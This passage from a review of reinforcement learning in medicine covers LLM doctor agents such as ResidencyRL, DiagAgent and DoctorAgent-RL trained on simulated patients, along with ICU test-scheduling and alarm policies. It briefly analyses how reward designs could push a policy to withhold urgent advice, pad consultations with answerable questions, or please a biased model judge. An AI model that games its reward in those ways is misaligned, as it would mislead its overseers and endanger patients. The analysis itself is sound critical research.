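A classifier that saw every recorded symptom reached only 37.6% accuracy, so RL was close to the limit of what can be predicted from these records. Either 245 cases are too few, or symptoms alone can't separate these diseases. Song and colleagues consider this limit reasonable because human experts in telemedicine diagnose correctly about 38% of the time, but the study they cite was about websites that treat skin disease.

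### What the simulated patients leave out

The simulated patients in these studies choose from a short list of fixed answers, which Lin and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. A real patient might say "my chest feels heavy on the stairs", and a person or program must record that as chest pain before any of these policies can use it. The accuracy figures don't include mistakes made in this step. Newer simulated patients run by language models can answer in sentences.

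The simulated patients also don't misremember or misunderstand. Suppose a disease has a probability of 10%, and a symptom occurs in 80% of patients who have the disease and 10% of those who don't. If answers are always correct, a "yes" raises the probability of the disease to 47%. If one answer in ten is wrong, a "yes" should raise it only to 31%. A system trained on perfectly reliable patients will act on the higher figure and may stop asking too soon.

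Concealment is harder to correct than random error. A patient who hides heavy drinking will probably deny it again when the system asks in a different way, so asking more questions makes the wrong answer look more certain.

Every simulated patient has one of the diseases on the system's list. The MuZhi dataset covers four diseases, so a system trained on it would give one of those four diagnoses even to a child with a different disease or none.

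## Language models trained in simulated consultations

The symptom checkers in the previous section had to learn medicine from scratch, mostly from yes-or-no answers. In 2025 and 2026, researchers turned to large language models, which have already learned a lot of medicine from textbooks, papers and websites, so RL only has to change how they use it with a patient. In training, a second language model plays the patient and answers in sentences, and often a third grades the consultation. In some projects a language model also writes the cases and their correct diagnoses, so no expert has to label the training data.

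Language models need this training because they are much better at solving a written case than at questioning a patient. For example, on CRAFT-MD, a test with 1,273 cases, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the right diagnosis 81.3% of the time when it could read the whole case, but only 58.1% of the time when it had to get the information from a simulated patient (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026, *ResidencyRL*).

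### Fifty-seven thousand generated cases

Google researchers and several hospital doctors published ResidencyRL in August 2026. They trained Gemini 3.5 Flash on 57,453 cases written by another Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each case, a program draws the patient's age, sex, home city and personality from US statistics and picks one of 81 reasons for seeing a doctor, from palpitations to travel advice. Gemini 3.1 Pro then writes the symptoms, medical history, medications and correct diagnosis, using the links between symptoms and diseases in DDXPlus, the synthetic dataset described earlier. Finally, a language model checks each case and accepts, corrects or rejects it.

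Most of the cases (49,870) are routine online consultations. In another 5,000, the patient withholds a decisive fact unless the doctor specifically asks for it. In the remaining 2,583, which are adversarial, the patient might play down the symptoms of a heart attack, hide an addiction or demand an unsafe treatment. Adversarial cases made up 2% of the training mix.

Gemini 3.5 Flash also plays the patient. It is told to keep answers under about 50 words, to answer only the first question when the doctor asks several at once, and to reveal background details only when asked directly. In the hardest adversarial cases, the patient deceives the doctor for several turns and tells the truth only after persistent, sympathetic questioning. Liévin and colleagues describe the patients in earlier simulators as cooperative, so this is more realistic. But it also teaches the policy that persistence eventually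 works, and some real patients will keep denying that they drink, however often a doctor asks.

An episode can contain up to 60 messages and 8 tool calls. The policy uses the tools to read the patient's chart and to submit a diagnosis, a list of alternatives, an urgency level, a treatment plan and notes.

### One consultation

One of the generated patients, Wendi, is 33 and has swollen lips. Two weeks earlier she started taking lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug that occasionally causes angioedema, a swelling that can block the airway. Her instructions are to be polite but terse, and to call the drug "a blood pressure pill" unless the doctor asks what it is.

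The policy first asks whether the patient has trouble breathing, swallowing or speaking, and she doesn't. She then says that the swelling began the night before, affects both lips, doesn't itch and came without hives, which makes an ordinary allergy less likely. The policy next asks whether she takes anything for her blood pressure, then asks for the drug's exact name. After a few more questions, it diagnoses angioedema caused by lisinopril and classes the case as an emergency. Its plan is to stop the drug immediately, monitor her airway in an emergency department and switch her to a different type of blood-pressure drug.

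A less careful policy might have moved on after hearing about the pill and diagnosed an allergy. But after learning the drug's name, this policy still asks six more rounds of questions, including some about smoking and dental work, before it declares an emergency. It never tells Wendi to stop taking the pill or go to hospital, only that a provider will be with her shortly, which is safe only if a clinician takes over within minutes. The reward may encourage this omission, because it deducts 2 points for revealing the plan meant for clinicians.

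The simulated patient, Wendi, also makes a mistake. Her record lists a drink or two at weekends, but she answers "no" when the policy asks about smoking, alcohol and drugs.

### From ratings to a reward

When the consultation ends, Gemini 3.1 Pro acts as a judge and compares the policy's work with the correct answers for the case. It rates 26 aspects, nearly all on a scale from 1 to 5. The program converts each rating to a number between 0 and 1 and averages the numbers within six areas. The reward is

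$$R=3\left[\tfrac{2}{9}r_{\text{diagnosis}}+\tfrac{3}{9}r_{\text{management}}+\tfrac{1}{9}\left(r_{\text{history}}+r_{\text{communication}}+r_{\text{notes}}+r_{\text{style}}\right)\right]-\text{penalties}$$

A perfect consultation earns 3 points. The model loses 2 points for inventing clinical information and 3 for recommending something harmful. In adversarial cases, it also loses 3 points each for missing a red flag (a sign of a possible emergency) and for rating the case as less urgent than it is, and 2 for skipping a required safety question. The penalty for long consultations rises from 0.1 points at 30 turns to 1 point at 40. Without this penalty, the policy tended to ask about as many symptoms as it could.

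Diagnosis contributes at most 0.67 points, the same as communication and style together, although a wrong diagnosis will usually spoil the management plan too. The penalties total at most 3 points, so a policy that has already missed a red flag loses nothing more by underrating the urgency.

### Learning from several attempts at one case

ResidencyRL uses GRPO, the method also used to train MedVLM-R1. GRPO scores each attempt by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. In ResidencyRL, each attempt is a whole consultation, and all the consultations in a group are with the same patient.

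The table shows four invented attempts at Wendi's case. The example assumes that the judge scores out of 5 and gives 5 for a correct diagnosis, 2 for both diagnosis and management when the diagnosis is wrong, and 4 for everything else.

| Attempt | Reward | Score within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the drug's name, right diagnosis | 2.42 | +0.90 |
| The same, but takes 35 turns | 1.87 | +0.54 |
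| Never asks for the name, diagnoses an allergy | 1.42 | +0.25 |
| The same, and tells her to keep taking the pill | −1.58 | −1.69 |

The average reward is 1.03 and the standard deviation is 1.55. Training makes the policy's words in the first three attempts more likely and those in the fourth less likely. The third attempt gets a positive score despite its wrong diagnosis because the fourth was so much worse. Without the fourth attempt, the third would score −1.18. Over many groups, attempts that ask for the drug's name score higher on average.

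Every word in an attempt gets the same score, so in the first attempt GRPO rewards a question about dental work as much as the question about the pill. The policy can learn which question mattered only because, over many consultations, asking for drug names is associated with higher rewards and asking about dental work mostly isn't. Using 26 ratings instead of a simple right or wrong also helps, because fewer groups have identical rewards, and the policy learns nothing from those groups.

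GRPO also limits how far one group can change the policy. If ρ is the new probability of a word divided by its old probability, and A is the attempt's score, training maximises

$$\min\left(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\right)$$

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2 and a positive score, raising a word's probability by more than 20% in one update brings no extra benefit. In *Real-World Doctor Agent with Proactive Consultation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) add a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model and leave the patient's words out of the calculation, since the policy didn't choose them.

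### What the training changed

Liévin and colleagues first compared the trained policy with the original Gemini 3.5 Flash on 200 new routine cases and 200 new adversarial cases, using the same case generator and judge as in training. The table shows the results for the adversarial cases.

| Adversarial cases | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Good diagnosis | 81.0% | 88.0% |
| Missed a red flag | 45.5% | 31.5% |
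| Skipped a required safety question | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| Took a harmful action | 21.5% | 16.5% |
| Underrated the urgency | 4.0% | 4.5% |

A diagnosis counts as good if the judge rates it at least 4 out of 5, meaning the list of possible diseases includes the right one and has only minor omissions. On routine cases, the share of good diagnoses rose only from 86.4% to 88.4%.

Missed red flags fell by 31%, but the trained policy still missed at least one in nearly a third of the adversarial cases. The policy can miss a red flag even when its diagnosis is right, if it never rules out a more dangerous condition. The fall in harmful actions is small enough that it could be due to chance.

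The policy improved most at asking questions that the original model had mostly skipped. In routine cases, its rating for asking about the patient's work, home life and habits rose from 1.31 to 2.64 out of 5, which is still poor. During training, the typical consultation also grew from about 18 turns to 23.

Putting five of the best consultations from RL training into the original model's prompt raised its score for thorough history-taking from 0.40 to 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the RL-trained model scored 0.62. Supervised fine-tuning on the same consultations would have been a tougher comparison.

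### Tests with other cases and other judges

A policy can learn to get higher scores from its judge without getting better at medicine, so Liévin and colleagues treat tests outside the training set-up as their main evidence.

In the most persuasive of these tests, board-certified physicians compared the trained and untrained models without knowing which was which. Clinicians had designed the cases. Both models ran inside AMIE, a Google consultation system whose prompts and tools the company had tuned for the untrained model. The physicians preferred the trained model overall in 87.6% of 97 cases (95% interval roughly 80% to 93%). They preferred its information gathering in 90.7% of cases and its diagnostic assessment in 66.0%. They preferred the safety of its treatment plan in 42.3% and saw no difference in 54.6%.

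This comparison shows that doctors thought RL had improved the model, but not how the model compares with a doctor or whether patients would do better. The physicians read finished consultations, so they didn't have to answer the extra questions themselves. In a separate review of 100 cancer cases, oncologists found the trained model's questions more targeted but noted that it often asked several at once, which could overwhelm a patient.

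Two outside tests measured diagnostic accuracy with different simulated patients and scoring methods. On AgentClinic, accuracy rose from 81.4% to 85.6% on 215 exam-style cases and from 53.5% to 60.0% on 200 cases from MIMIC. Neither gain was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.18 and p = 0.08), but combining the two tests gives a p-value of about 0.03.

On CRAFT-MD, accuracy when the model had to question the patient rose from 58.1% to 62.8%. Liévin and colleagues call this gain non-significant too, but that seems overcautious, because their published intervals suggest that a difference this large would occur by chance only about one time in a hundred.

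The CRAFT-MD result is weaker evidence that the model got better at asking questions. Its accuracy in consultations rose by 4.7 points, but its accuracy when it could read the whole case also rose, from 81.3% to 84.5%. Only 1.5 points of the gain are therefore specific to consultations, and a difference that small could easily be chance. After training, the model was still 22 points less accurate when it had to question the patient than when it could read the whole case.

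Gains were clearer on a Google test that follows 120 simulated patients over three visits. Scores rose from 80.1% to 88.4% for management reasoning and from 83.7% to 92.2% for communication, but hardly changed for diagnosis and management decisions (90.4% to 90.7%). Gemini 3.1 Pro was again the judge.

Liévin and colleagues also compared a Gemini judge's ratings with the physicians' preferences on the 97 cases, using marking criteria written for each case. Where the physicians preferred the trained model, the judge typically rated it 0.61 points higher than the untrained one on a five-point scale. In the other 12 cases, where the physicians preferred the untrained model or saw no difference, the judge still typically rated the trained model 0.31 points higher. The judge's ratings therefore reflect larger improvements, but they are biased towards the model that trained on similar ratings.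 They also leave little room to show improvement in diagnosis, where the average on the full set of 299 cases was 4.98 before training and 5.00 after.

### Other medical language models trained with RL

Several other groups have trained language models to conduct consultations or order tests. *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents DiagAgent, which orders tests for hospital patients. DoctorAgent-RL, by Feng and colleagues, questions patients, then gives a diagnosis and recommendations. *Doctor-R1* (2025) adds a store of good past consultations for the policy to draw on.

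*Salus* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses one small model in three roles: listing possible diseases, deciding whether to continue, and proposing tests. The model's reward discourages stopping too early.

The Chinese company Baichuan has trained two language models in simulated consultations. Liévin and colleagues explain that *Baichuan-M2* (2025) learns from fragments of consultations in which one program plays a patient from a medical record and another writes the marking criteria. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) splits the consultation into asking questions, listing possible diseases, ordering tests and making the diagnosis, with a separate reward for each stage. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) applies the approach to psychiatry.

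| System | Training cases | Actions | A main result from its developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResidencyRL | 57,453 generated cases | Talk, diagnose, plan treatment, write notes | 88.0% good diagnoses in adversarial cases, up from 81.0% |
| DiagAgent | 15,324 cases from MIMIC | Order a test or diagnose, up to 12 turns | 62.7% correct diagnoses, compared with 47.6% for supervised fine-tuning |
| DoctorAgent-RL | 8,086 dialogues based on real consultations | Ask or diagnose, up to 10 turns | Exact diagnosis for 70% of 20 real patients |
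| Doctor-R1 | Simulated patients | Talk, about 10 turns | 47.2 for communication on HealthBench, compared with 22.1 for Baichuan-M2 |
| Salus | About 8,600 cases from health records | Order tests or diagnose | 83.6% correct diagnoses, compared with 80.3% for GPT-5.2 |
| Baichuan-M2 | Simulated patients based on records | Talk | Experts preferred its communication to gpt-oss-120B's in 67% of ratings |
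| Baichuan-M3 | Simulated patients | Talk, list diseases, order tests | 74.9 for questioning, compared with 62.5 for GPT-5.2-High |

The systems can't be ranked from these results, because each result comes from a different benchmark and the developers often built the benchmark themselves. Baichuan-M3 came first on ScanBench, where it scored more than 20 points higher than human doctors for questioning. On Qiu and colleagues' DiagBench, the Baichuan models generally did worse than general-purpose models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3 when they had to order tests and diagnose the patient themselves.

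*Salus 7B*'s developers warn in its model card on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, that rewording the three fixed instructions may substantially reduce performance. They add that the benchmark results are not evidence of clinical safety.

The main reward in DoctorAgent-RL counts the words that the policy's diagnosis and advice share with the correct answers. Training uses no language model as a judge, so it is harder for the policy to earn points with persuasive wording. But word overlap is a crude measure of medical accuracy. The answer "type 1 diabetes" gets two-thirds of the marks for diagnosis when the correct answer is "type 2 diabetes", while "heart attack" gets nothing if the record says "myocardial infarction".

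The policy also earns 1 point for every question the patient answers normally and loses 2 when the patient refuses to answer. Nine answered questions are worth 9 points, nearly as much as the 10 points for a perfect diagnosis and perfect advice. This scoring rewards asking many answerable questions, whether or not they help. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the system takes relatively many turns but argue that the questions are useful.

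Unlike the others, Feng and colleagues had 20 real patients consult the system online about their own health problems. It gave exactly the right diagnosis to 14 of them (70%). With so few patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from 46% to 88%, and Feng and colleagues call for larger trials.

### RL against supervised fine-tuning

DiagAgent provides the most direct evidence on whether RL learns more from the same cases than supervised learning does. Its simulator, DiagGym, is a language model that Qiu and colleagues trained on the records of 114,239 hospital admissions in MIMIC. Given a patient's history, final diagnosis and earlier results, DiagGym generates a plausible result for any test the policy orders.

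DiagGym can therefore fill the gaps that unordered tests leave in stored records. Three physicians reviewed 100 simulated cases, and at least two judged the results coherent in 95 of them. But DiagGym learned only from tests that doctors had a reason to order, so it may produce too many positive results for patients who would not normally have had the test. DiagGym also receives the diagnosis as input when it generates a result. If this makes its scan and blood test results clearer than real ones, the policy's task is easier than a doctor's.

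The reward is 1 point for the right diagnosis, up to 0.5 for ordering the same tests as in the reference case, and 0.1 for finishing within 12 turns. The table shows diagnostic accuracy for three base models. Supervised fine-tuning and RL used the same set of cases.

| Base model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.9% | 45.3% | 61.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 25.6% | 47.1% | 53.3% |
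| Qwen2.5-14B | 34.9% | 47.6% | 62.7% |

Models trained with RL were 6 to 16 points more accurate than those trained with supervised fine-tuning, and they used fewer turns. Training the supervised models for longer didn't close the gap. Most of RL's gain came from the reward for the right diagnosis. Adding the reward for matching the reference tests raised accuracy by only 1 to 4 points, though it made the models' choice of tests much more like the doctors'.

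However, DiagGym supplied the test results in this comparison, so the RL models were evaluated in the simulator they had practised in. They had also benefited indirectly from the 114,239 records used to train DiagGym, while the supervised models had only the 15,324 training cases. Some of RL's advantage may therefore come from additional data or familiarity with the simulator. A comparison using real test results would help to settle this.

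Qiu and colleagues tested DiagAgent on real results, but without letting it choose the tests. When the 14-billion-parameter version saw all the results in the reference case, it diagnosed 87.9% of cases correctly, 25 percentage points more than when it chose its own tests in DiagGym. Like Gemini on CRAFT-MD, it is much better at interpreting information than at deciding what information to gather.

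In one of its failures, DiagAgent correctly diagnosed a ruptured ectopic pregnancy, a life-threatening emergency, but didn't call for resuscitation or alert a surgical team. Qiu and colleagues point out that they trained it only to diagnose.

### Where the labels went

Doctors did not have to label ResidencyRL's 57,453 training cases, because Gemini writes each case around a known diagnosis. REFUEL's program similarly picked a disease before drawing the symptoms. The judge's task is also easier than the policy's, because the judge is given the correct diagnosis.

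The medical knowledge in this training comes from DDXPlus and from whatever Gemini learned before. Suppose Gemini wrongly treats fever as a necessary sign of some disease. Gemini 3.1 Pro would give every patient with that disease a fever and probably approve the cases when it checks them. Gemini 3.5 Flash would report the fever when it plays the patient, and the judge may mark down a policy that suspects the disease in someone without one. Nothing in the training would reveal the mistake. Liévin and colleagues write that outside clinical evidence is needed to keep the models from converging on "shared blind spots".

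The physicians' ratings and the outside benchmarks provide some of this evidence. The physicians also judged 99 of 100 simulated consultations realistic, but clinicians had designed those cases, so this is only weak evidence that the cases Gemini wrote for training are realistic. A more direct check would be to have doctors diagnose a few hundred of the training cases without seeing the answers and count how often they disagree with Gemini. This would require expert labels, but far fewer than 57,000.

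The other projects relied on large numbers of labels, which took little effort to obtain because hospitals and websites had already collected them. DiagGym learned from more than 100,000 records with a final diagnosis, and DoctorAgent-RL used thousands of real consultations. Qiu and colleagues compared RL with supervised fine-tuning on a single set of training cases, so their results don't show whether RL would need fewer cases to reach the same accuracy.

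Much of the experts' work has moved from training to testing. For ResidencyRL, clinicians designed 299 test cases, wrote and reviewed another 300 about cancer, and compared pairs of consultations. For DiagBench, physicians reviewed 2,257 cases and wrote 3,318 marking criteria. This is still a lot of work, but the amount doesn't grow with the number of training cases.

Researchers in this area often use related models for several jobs. DiagAgent's best versions, its simulator and its training judge are all Qwen models, as are DoctorAgent-RL's policy and simulated patient. Qiu and colleagues reduced the overlap by using OpenAI's GPT-4o for some of the final grading. Feng and colleagues also tested their system on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. It scored 22.3%, the highest of the small open models they compared. *ProMed* (2025), which also trains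 on simulated patients, acknowledges that the model simulating the patient may introduce biases.

Other researchers rely less on invented patients. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines RL and supervised learning on real hospital cases of four abdominal diseases. In *TrustMed-RL* (2026), each episode follows a published case and usually takes 20 to 30 decisions. The policy can hand the patient over to a human. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) uses simulators with fixed rules, which are less realistic but make it easier to see what RL has changed.

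ResidencyRL's training covered only single, text-based visits by English-speaking patients in the United States. The policy could order tests but never received the results, and the judge rated its treatment plans without information about what would have happened to the patient. Liévin and colleagues say it is unknown whether the skills will carry over to real care, and that finding out will require tests with human actors and studies of real patients.

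## Monitoring policies tested on recorded patient data

Patient monitoring can go on for days or years, and most of that time nothing is wrong. Someone has to decide when to take each measurement, when to warn the staff, and when to call a patient back for another visit. Researchers have tried RL for all three decisions and have tested most of the policies on old records. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 studies of offline RL in healthcare. Forty-five had evaluated their policies only on historical data, and three had run a trial with people.

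A program replays a patient's record by stepping through it and logging what the policy would do at each point. The patient's recorded course stays the same whatever the policy chooses. This matters less for measurements than for drugs, because a blood test rarely changes an illness. If the record contains the test result, the replay can reveal it.

### When to measure

Intensive-care units track heart rate and blood pressure continuously, but a white blood cell count requires a blood sample. *An Optimal Policy for Patient Laboratory Tests in Intensive Care Units* (Cheng, Prasad and Engelhardt, 2018) reports that doctors in these units order many redundant tests, sometimes because several doctors are treating the same patient. The extra tests cost money, and frequent blood sampling can contribute to anaemia.

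The state is the same as in the monitoring problem described earlier, but the only actions are to measure something or to wait. The usual reward is the gain in prediction minus a price for each measurement:

$$r=\text{gain in prediction}-\lambda\sum_{m}c_m$$

Here c_m is the price of measurement m, the sum covers the measurements taken at that step, and λ sets the weight of the prices.

Cheng and colleagues used a more elaborate reward for four blood tests: white cell count, lactate, creatinine and urea nitrogen. They trained a policy on 3,636 MIMIC admissions and tested it on 2,424 others. Each hour, the policy decides whether to order each test. An order earns reward if an organ failure score has just risen by at least two points, if doctors start a treatment such as antibiotics or dialysis in the next hour, or if the forecast value is far from the last result. Repeating a test carries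 a penalty of 0.85 after one hour, 0.37 after six hours and 0.02 after a day. The researchers kept the three rewards and the penalty separate instead of adding them up. The policy orders a test only if ordering looks better than waiting on all four, with some leeway that they could adjust for cost.

On the test patients, the policy recommended 12,358 white cell counts, 44% fewer than the 22,172 that doctors had ordered. For lactate, the reduction was 27%. These reductions depend on a counting rule. Cheng and colleagues had adjusted the policy to recommend about as many tests as doctors ordered in the training data, but on the test patients they counted a run of recommendations with no doctor's order in between as a single order. They did this because the replay never carries out a recommendation, so the policy may keep repeating it. However, a patient tested at 9 a.m. might also have needed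 a second test at 3 p.m., which the rule leaves out, so the true saving is probably smaller.

The policy also recommended white cell counts earlier, on average 13.2 hours before the next major treatment, compared with 9.1 hours for the doctors' orders. An earlier test helps only if its result would already have been abnormal, and the recorded data can't show that if nobody took a sample at that time. Cheng and colleagues did not measure how the policy would have affected diagnostic accuracy. They compared the policy with the doctors and with random ordering, but not with a simple rule such as a minimum interval between tests.

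*Dynamic Measurement Scheduling for Event Forecasting Using Deep RL* (Chang, Mai and Goldenberg, 2019) cites a children's intensive-care unit where a simple rule cut the frequency of blood tests by 87%. The paper's own system uses RL to choose among 39 measurements every half hour. Choosing a combination all at once would mean comparing about 550 billion options, so the policy picks one measurement at a time until it chooses to stop.

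The prediction gain in their reward comes from a supervised classifier that estimates the patient's risk of dying within 24 hours. If the patient died, the gain from a measurement is the amount by which it raises this estimate. If the patient survived, the gain is the amount by which it lowers the estimate. For example, if a blood test raises the estimate from 30% to 38% in a patient who died, and λ times the price is 0.02, the reward is 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06. This gives the policy feedback after every measurement instead of once at the end of the stay, but the classifier's accuracy limits how reliable that feedback is.

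In a replay of MIMIC records, the best policies took 31% fewer measurements than doctors for the same estimated gain in prediction. A version that valued each measurement separately took only 12% fewer. This is some evidence for choosing measurements jointly, since many blood values rise and fall together.

There are three reasons to doubt the 31%. First, Chang and colleagues trained the policy only on the last 24 hours of patients who died. Any rise in predicted risk earns reward in those patients, so the policy never learned to avoid measurements that make healthy patients look ill. Second, the policy's input at each step included the results of everything the doctors had measured earlier, even measurements the policy would have skipped. Third, taking every measurement did not produce the highest estimated gain. With an ideal predictor, extra information never makes predictions worse on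 average, so the classifier or the estimate of the gain must have been faulty. Chang and colleagues suspect that some measurements mislead the classifier.

Chronic diseases allow a cleaner test, because research cohorts often measure everyone on a fixed schedule. *Risk-Averse Active Sensing for Timely Outcome Prediction under Cost Pressure* (Qin, van der Schaar and Lee, 2023) uses records of 1,002 people in an Alzheimer's study with visits every six months. One part of the policy chooses the time of the next visit, and another chooses among two PET measurements, each with a penalty of 1, and two MRI measurements, each with a penalty of 0.5. The policy is also penalized if the disease stage predicted from the few measurements it took differs from the stage predicted from the full record.

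Most people in such a study stay stable for years, so a policy that minimises the average cost may take almost no measurements and miss the few who get worse. Qin and colleagues therefore trained on the patients for whom the policy was currently doing worst:

$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}=\mathbb{E}\left[C\mid C\ge\rho_\alpha\right]$$

C is the total cost for one patient, including prediction errors, and a fraction α of patients have costs above ρ_α. With α = 0.1, training reduces the average cost for the tenth of patients with the highest costs. In an experiment on synthetic patients, this lowered ρ_α from 20.0 to 10.4.

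The table shows the results for Alzheimer's disease. The timing error is the average gap between when the predicted probability of Alzheimer's first passes 50% and when it does so in predictions from the full record. *ASAC* (2019) is an earlier RL method for choosing measurements.

| Method | ROC-AUC | Measurement cost | Timing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense measurement | 0.747 | 26.9 | 0.59 |
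| Qin and colleagues' policy | 0.730 | 8.6 | 1.19 |
| The same without risk aversion, at fixed intervals | 0.704 | 3.6 | 2.36 |
| ASAC | 0.521 | 0.04 | 3.58 |

The policy cut measurement cost by 68% with only a small drop in ROC-AUC for separating the disease stages, but its timing error doubled. For a monitoring system, the delay may matter more than the drop in ROC-AUC. The policy's measurement cost was also 2.4 times that of the fixed-interval version, so some of its advantage may come from taking more measurements. A fixed schedule with the same measurement cost would have been a useful comparison. ASAC took almost no measurements and did little better than chance.

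*Contrastive Nonmyopic Objective Cost-Tradeoff Acquisition for Longitudinal Data* (Dinh, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method without RL that has since done better on similar problems. The method groups patients who would benefit from similar future measurements. For each group, it tries up to 5,000 measurement plans on the training records, adds up each plan's prediction errors and costs, and stores the best plan. It then matches a new patient to the nearest group, follows only the next step of that group's plan, and matches the patient again using the new results.

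Dinh and colleagues tested this on data from 4,796 people with or at risk of knee arthritis and on mood surveys from 544 people. At most budgets it predicted better than the RL methods, including ASAC and Qin and colleagues' policy. For knee pain, the RL policy ordered largely the same broad set of measurements at every visit. Plans can be tested on old records here because the measurements don't alter the disease and most of the results are on file, so there is little need to use RL to learn a plan's value by trial and error.

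### Rare events and uncertain times

Recorded deaths and transfers to intensive care can stand in for expert labels in monitoring, but few patients deteriorate. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) studied 19,611 MIMIC patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, of whom 1,881 died. They divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps, and only the last step shows whether the patient lived or died. If every stay had lasted the full 72 hours, about one training step in 190 would have ended in a death.

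Most random batches of 64 steps would contain no deaths, so Fatemi and colleagues added two final steps from patients who died to every batch. This helps the network learn, but it also makes death look more common. If this made final steps that end in death five times as frequent in training, a state in which 10% of patients die at the next step would have deaths in about 36% of its training examples. The network's estimates would then be useful for ranking patients but would not be reliable probabilities.

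The time of the event is also uncertain. Fatemi and colleagues counted a patient's last record as the moment of death, although that record may come hours or days before the death, for example when the patient asks to stop treatment. The onset of sepsis is even harder to date, because doctors often recognise it only when organs begin to fail. If the illness began at 8 a.m. but is labelled as starting at noon, training will treat a correct warning at 9 a.m. as premature or even false.

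Researchers can get more out of the records by first learning a summary of the patient without using outcomes. One network, ψ, compresses the history h_t into a short list of numbers. A second network, φ, uses that list and the next treatment a_t to predict the next set of measurements o_{t+1}. Training minimises

$$\sum_t\left\lVert o_{t+1}-\phi\big(\psi(h_t),a_t\big)\right\rVert^2$$

Every step in the record, including those from patients who recovered, supplies dozens of values to predict. RL then uses the list of numbers as its state, and the system only has to learn from the rare deaths which states are dangerous. Peng and colleagues' symptom checker used a similar second task, reconstructing the patient's symptoms rather than predicting future values.

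Killian, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, compared seven ways of summarising a patient's data, using records from 19,418 sepsis patients. A standard recurrent network, which reads the whole history, reduced prediction error by only 3% compared with a network that did not. Summaries longer than 64 numbers did not help. More worryingly, the summaries correlated only weakly with standard scores of illness severity unless the researchers added a training term that rewarded this correlation, so a summary can predict the next blood pressure reading fairly well without capturing how ill the patient is.

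The study did not vary the number of recorded deaths, so it can't show how many labels this approach saves. A supervised risk score could use the same summary, so any saving would not be specific to RL.

### When to warn

Suppose 10 of 1,000 patient-hours on a ward (1%) come shortly before a deterioration. A monitor that checks each hour with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would raise a correct alarm in 9 of those 10 hours and a false alarm in 99 of the other 990.

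| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Before a deterioration | 9 | 1 |
| Other hours | 99 | 891 |

Only 9 of the 108 alarms are correct, or about 8%, and staff who hear mostly false alarms may start to ignore them. Accuracy is a poor guide here, because the monitor is right in 90% of hours while one that never sounds would be right in 99%. The monitor raises 99 false alarms to detect 9 deteriorations, so the alarms are worth having only if missing a deterioration is more than 11 times as bad as a false alarm. To get as many correct alarms as false ones, the monitor would need a specificity of about 99.1%.

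A monitor could also respond to a suspicious reading by taking another measurement. If the second check were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first's, 45% of the patients who tested positive twice would be about to deteriorate. *SepsisLab* (2024) applies this idea to predicting sepsis, recommending further measurements when a patient may be at high risk but missing results make the prediction uncertain.

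Without that option, RL has little to add in a replay. The recorded vital signs continue in the same way whether or not the alarm sounds, so the value of later decisions cancels out, as it did in the brain-scan experiments. Let p be the probability that the patient is about to deteriorate, m the cost of missing it, and c the cost of a false alarm. Sounding the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p)c, and waiting has an expected cost of pm, so the alarm is better when

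$$p>\frac{c}{c+m}$$

With the penalties from the earlier testing example, 5 for a false alarm and 20 for a miss, the monitor should sound an alarm when the estimated risk p exceeds 20%. This rule is a supervised risk score with a threshold. If p is accurate, no RL policy can do better on this reward.

The supervised score doesn't need more expert labels either, since a program can mark the hours before a recorded deterioration as dangerous. In *Beyond Prediction*, Perera, Habib and colleagues (2025) argue that RL will transform healthcare, but they credit supervised learning with the main advances so far in several areas, including early warning. Chang and colleagues' classifier, for example, had a ROC-AUC of 0.950 for predicting death within 24 hours. That figure is somewhat inflated, because Chang and colleagues took the examples from the last day of each stay and so compared dying patients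 with survivors who were mostly about to leave.

The equivalence fails when an alarm affects later decisions. If only the first alarm for each patient counts, for example, sounding it now means a later alarm won't count. The equivalence also fails when patients share a limited number of devices, because giving a device to one patient takes it away from another, so a risk threshold for each patient isn't enough. *Optimizing Vital Sign Monitoring in Resource-Constrained Maternal Care* (2024) uses RL to decide which patients should wear the few available monitors. This is a restless bandit problem, because patients' conditions keep changing even when they aren't wearing a monitor. The experiments used simulated patients whose vital signs followed patterns in MIMIC, and a device could change a patient's course only when it triggered an alert.

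Other RL monitors have a reward that makes the task too easy. In *Adaptive Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Timely Healthcare Interventions*, Shaik, Tao and colleagues (2023) trained separate DQNs to monitor heart rate, breathing rate and temperature. At each reading, a DQN chooses one of five alert levels. It gains 10 points if its choice matches the level in the Modified Early Warning Score, a published table of normal and dangerous ranges, and loses between 1 and 4 points otherwise. For instance, the table puts a heart rate of 140 or more in the top level.

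A few lines of code that look up each reading in this table would earn the maximum reward. Shaik and colleagues report that their system outperformed other RL methods and two existing monitoring frameworks, but they did not compare it with this lookup. They also say the approach removes the need for large labelled datasets, but this is true only because the table supplies the right answer for every reading. Learning to reproduce the table doesn't show that the system can predict a deterioration. The readings came from wearable sensors, not from hospital patients.

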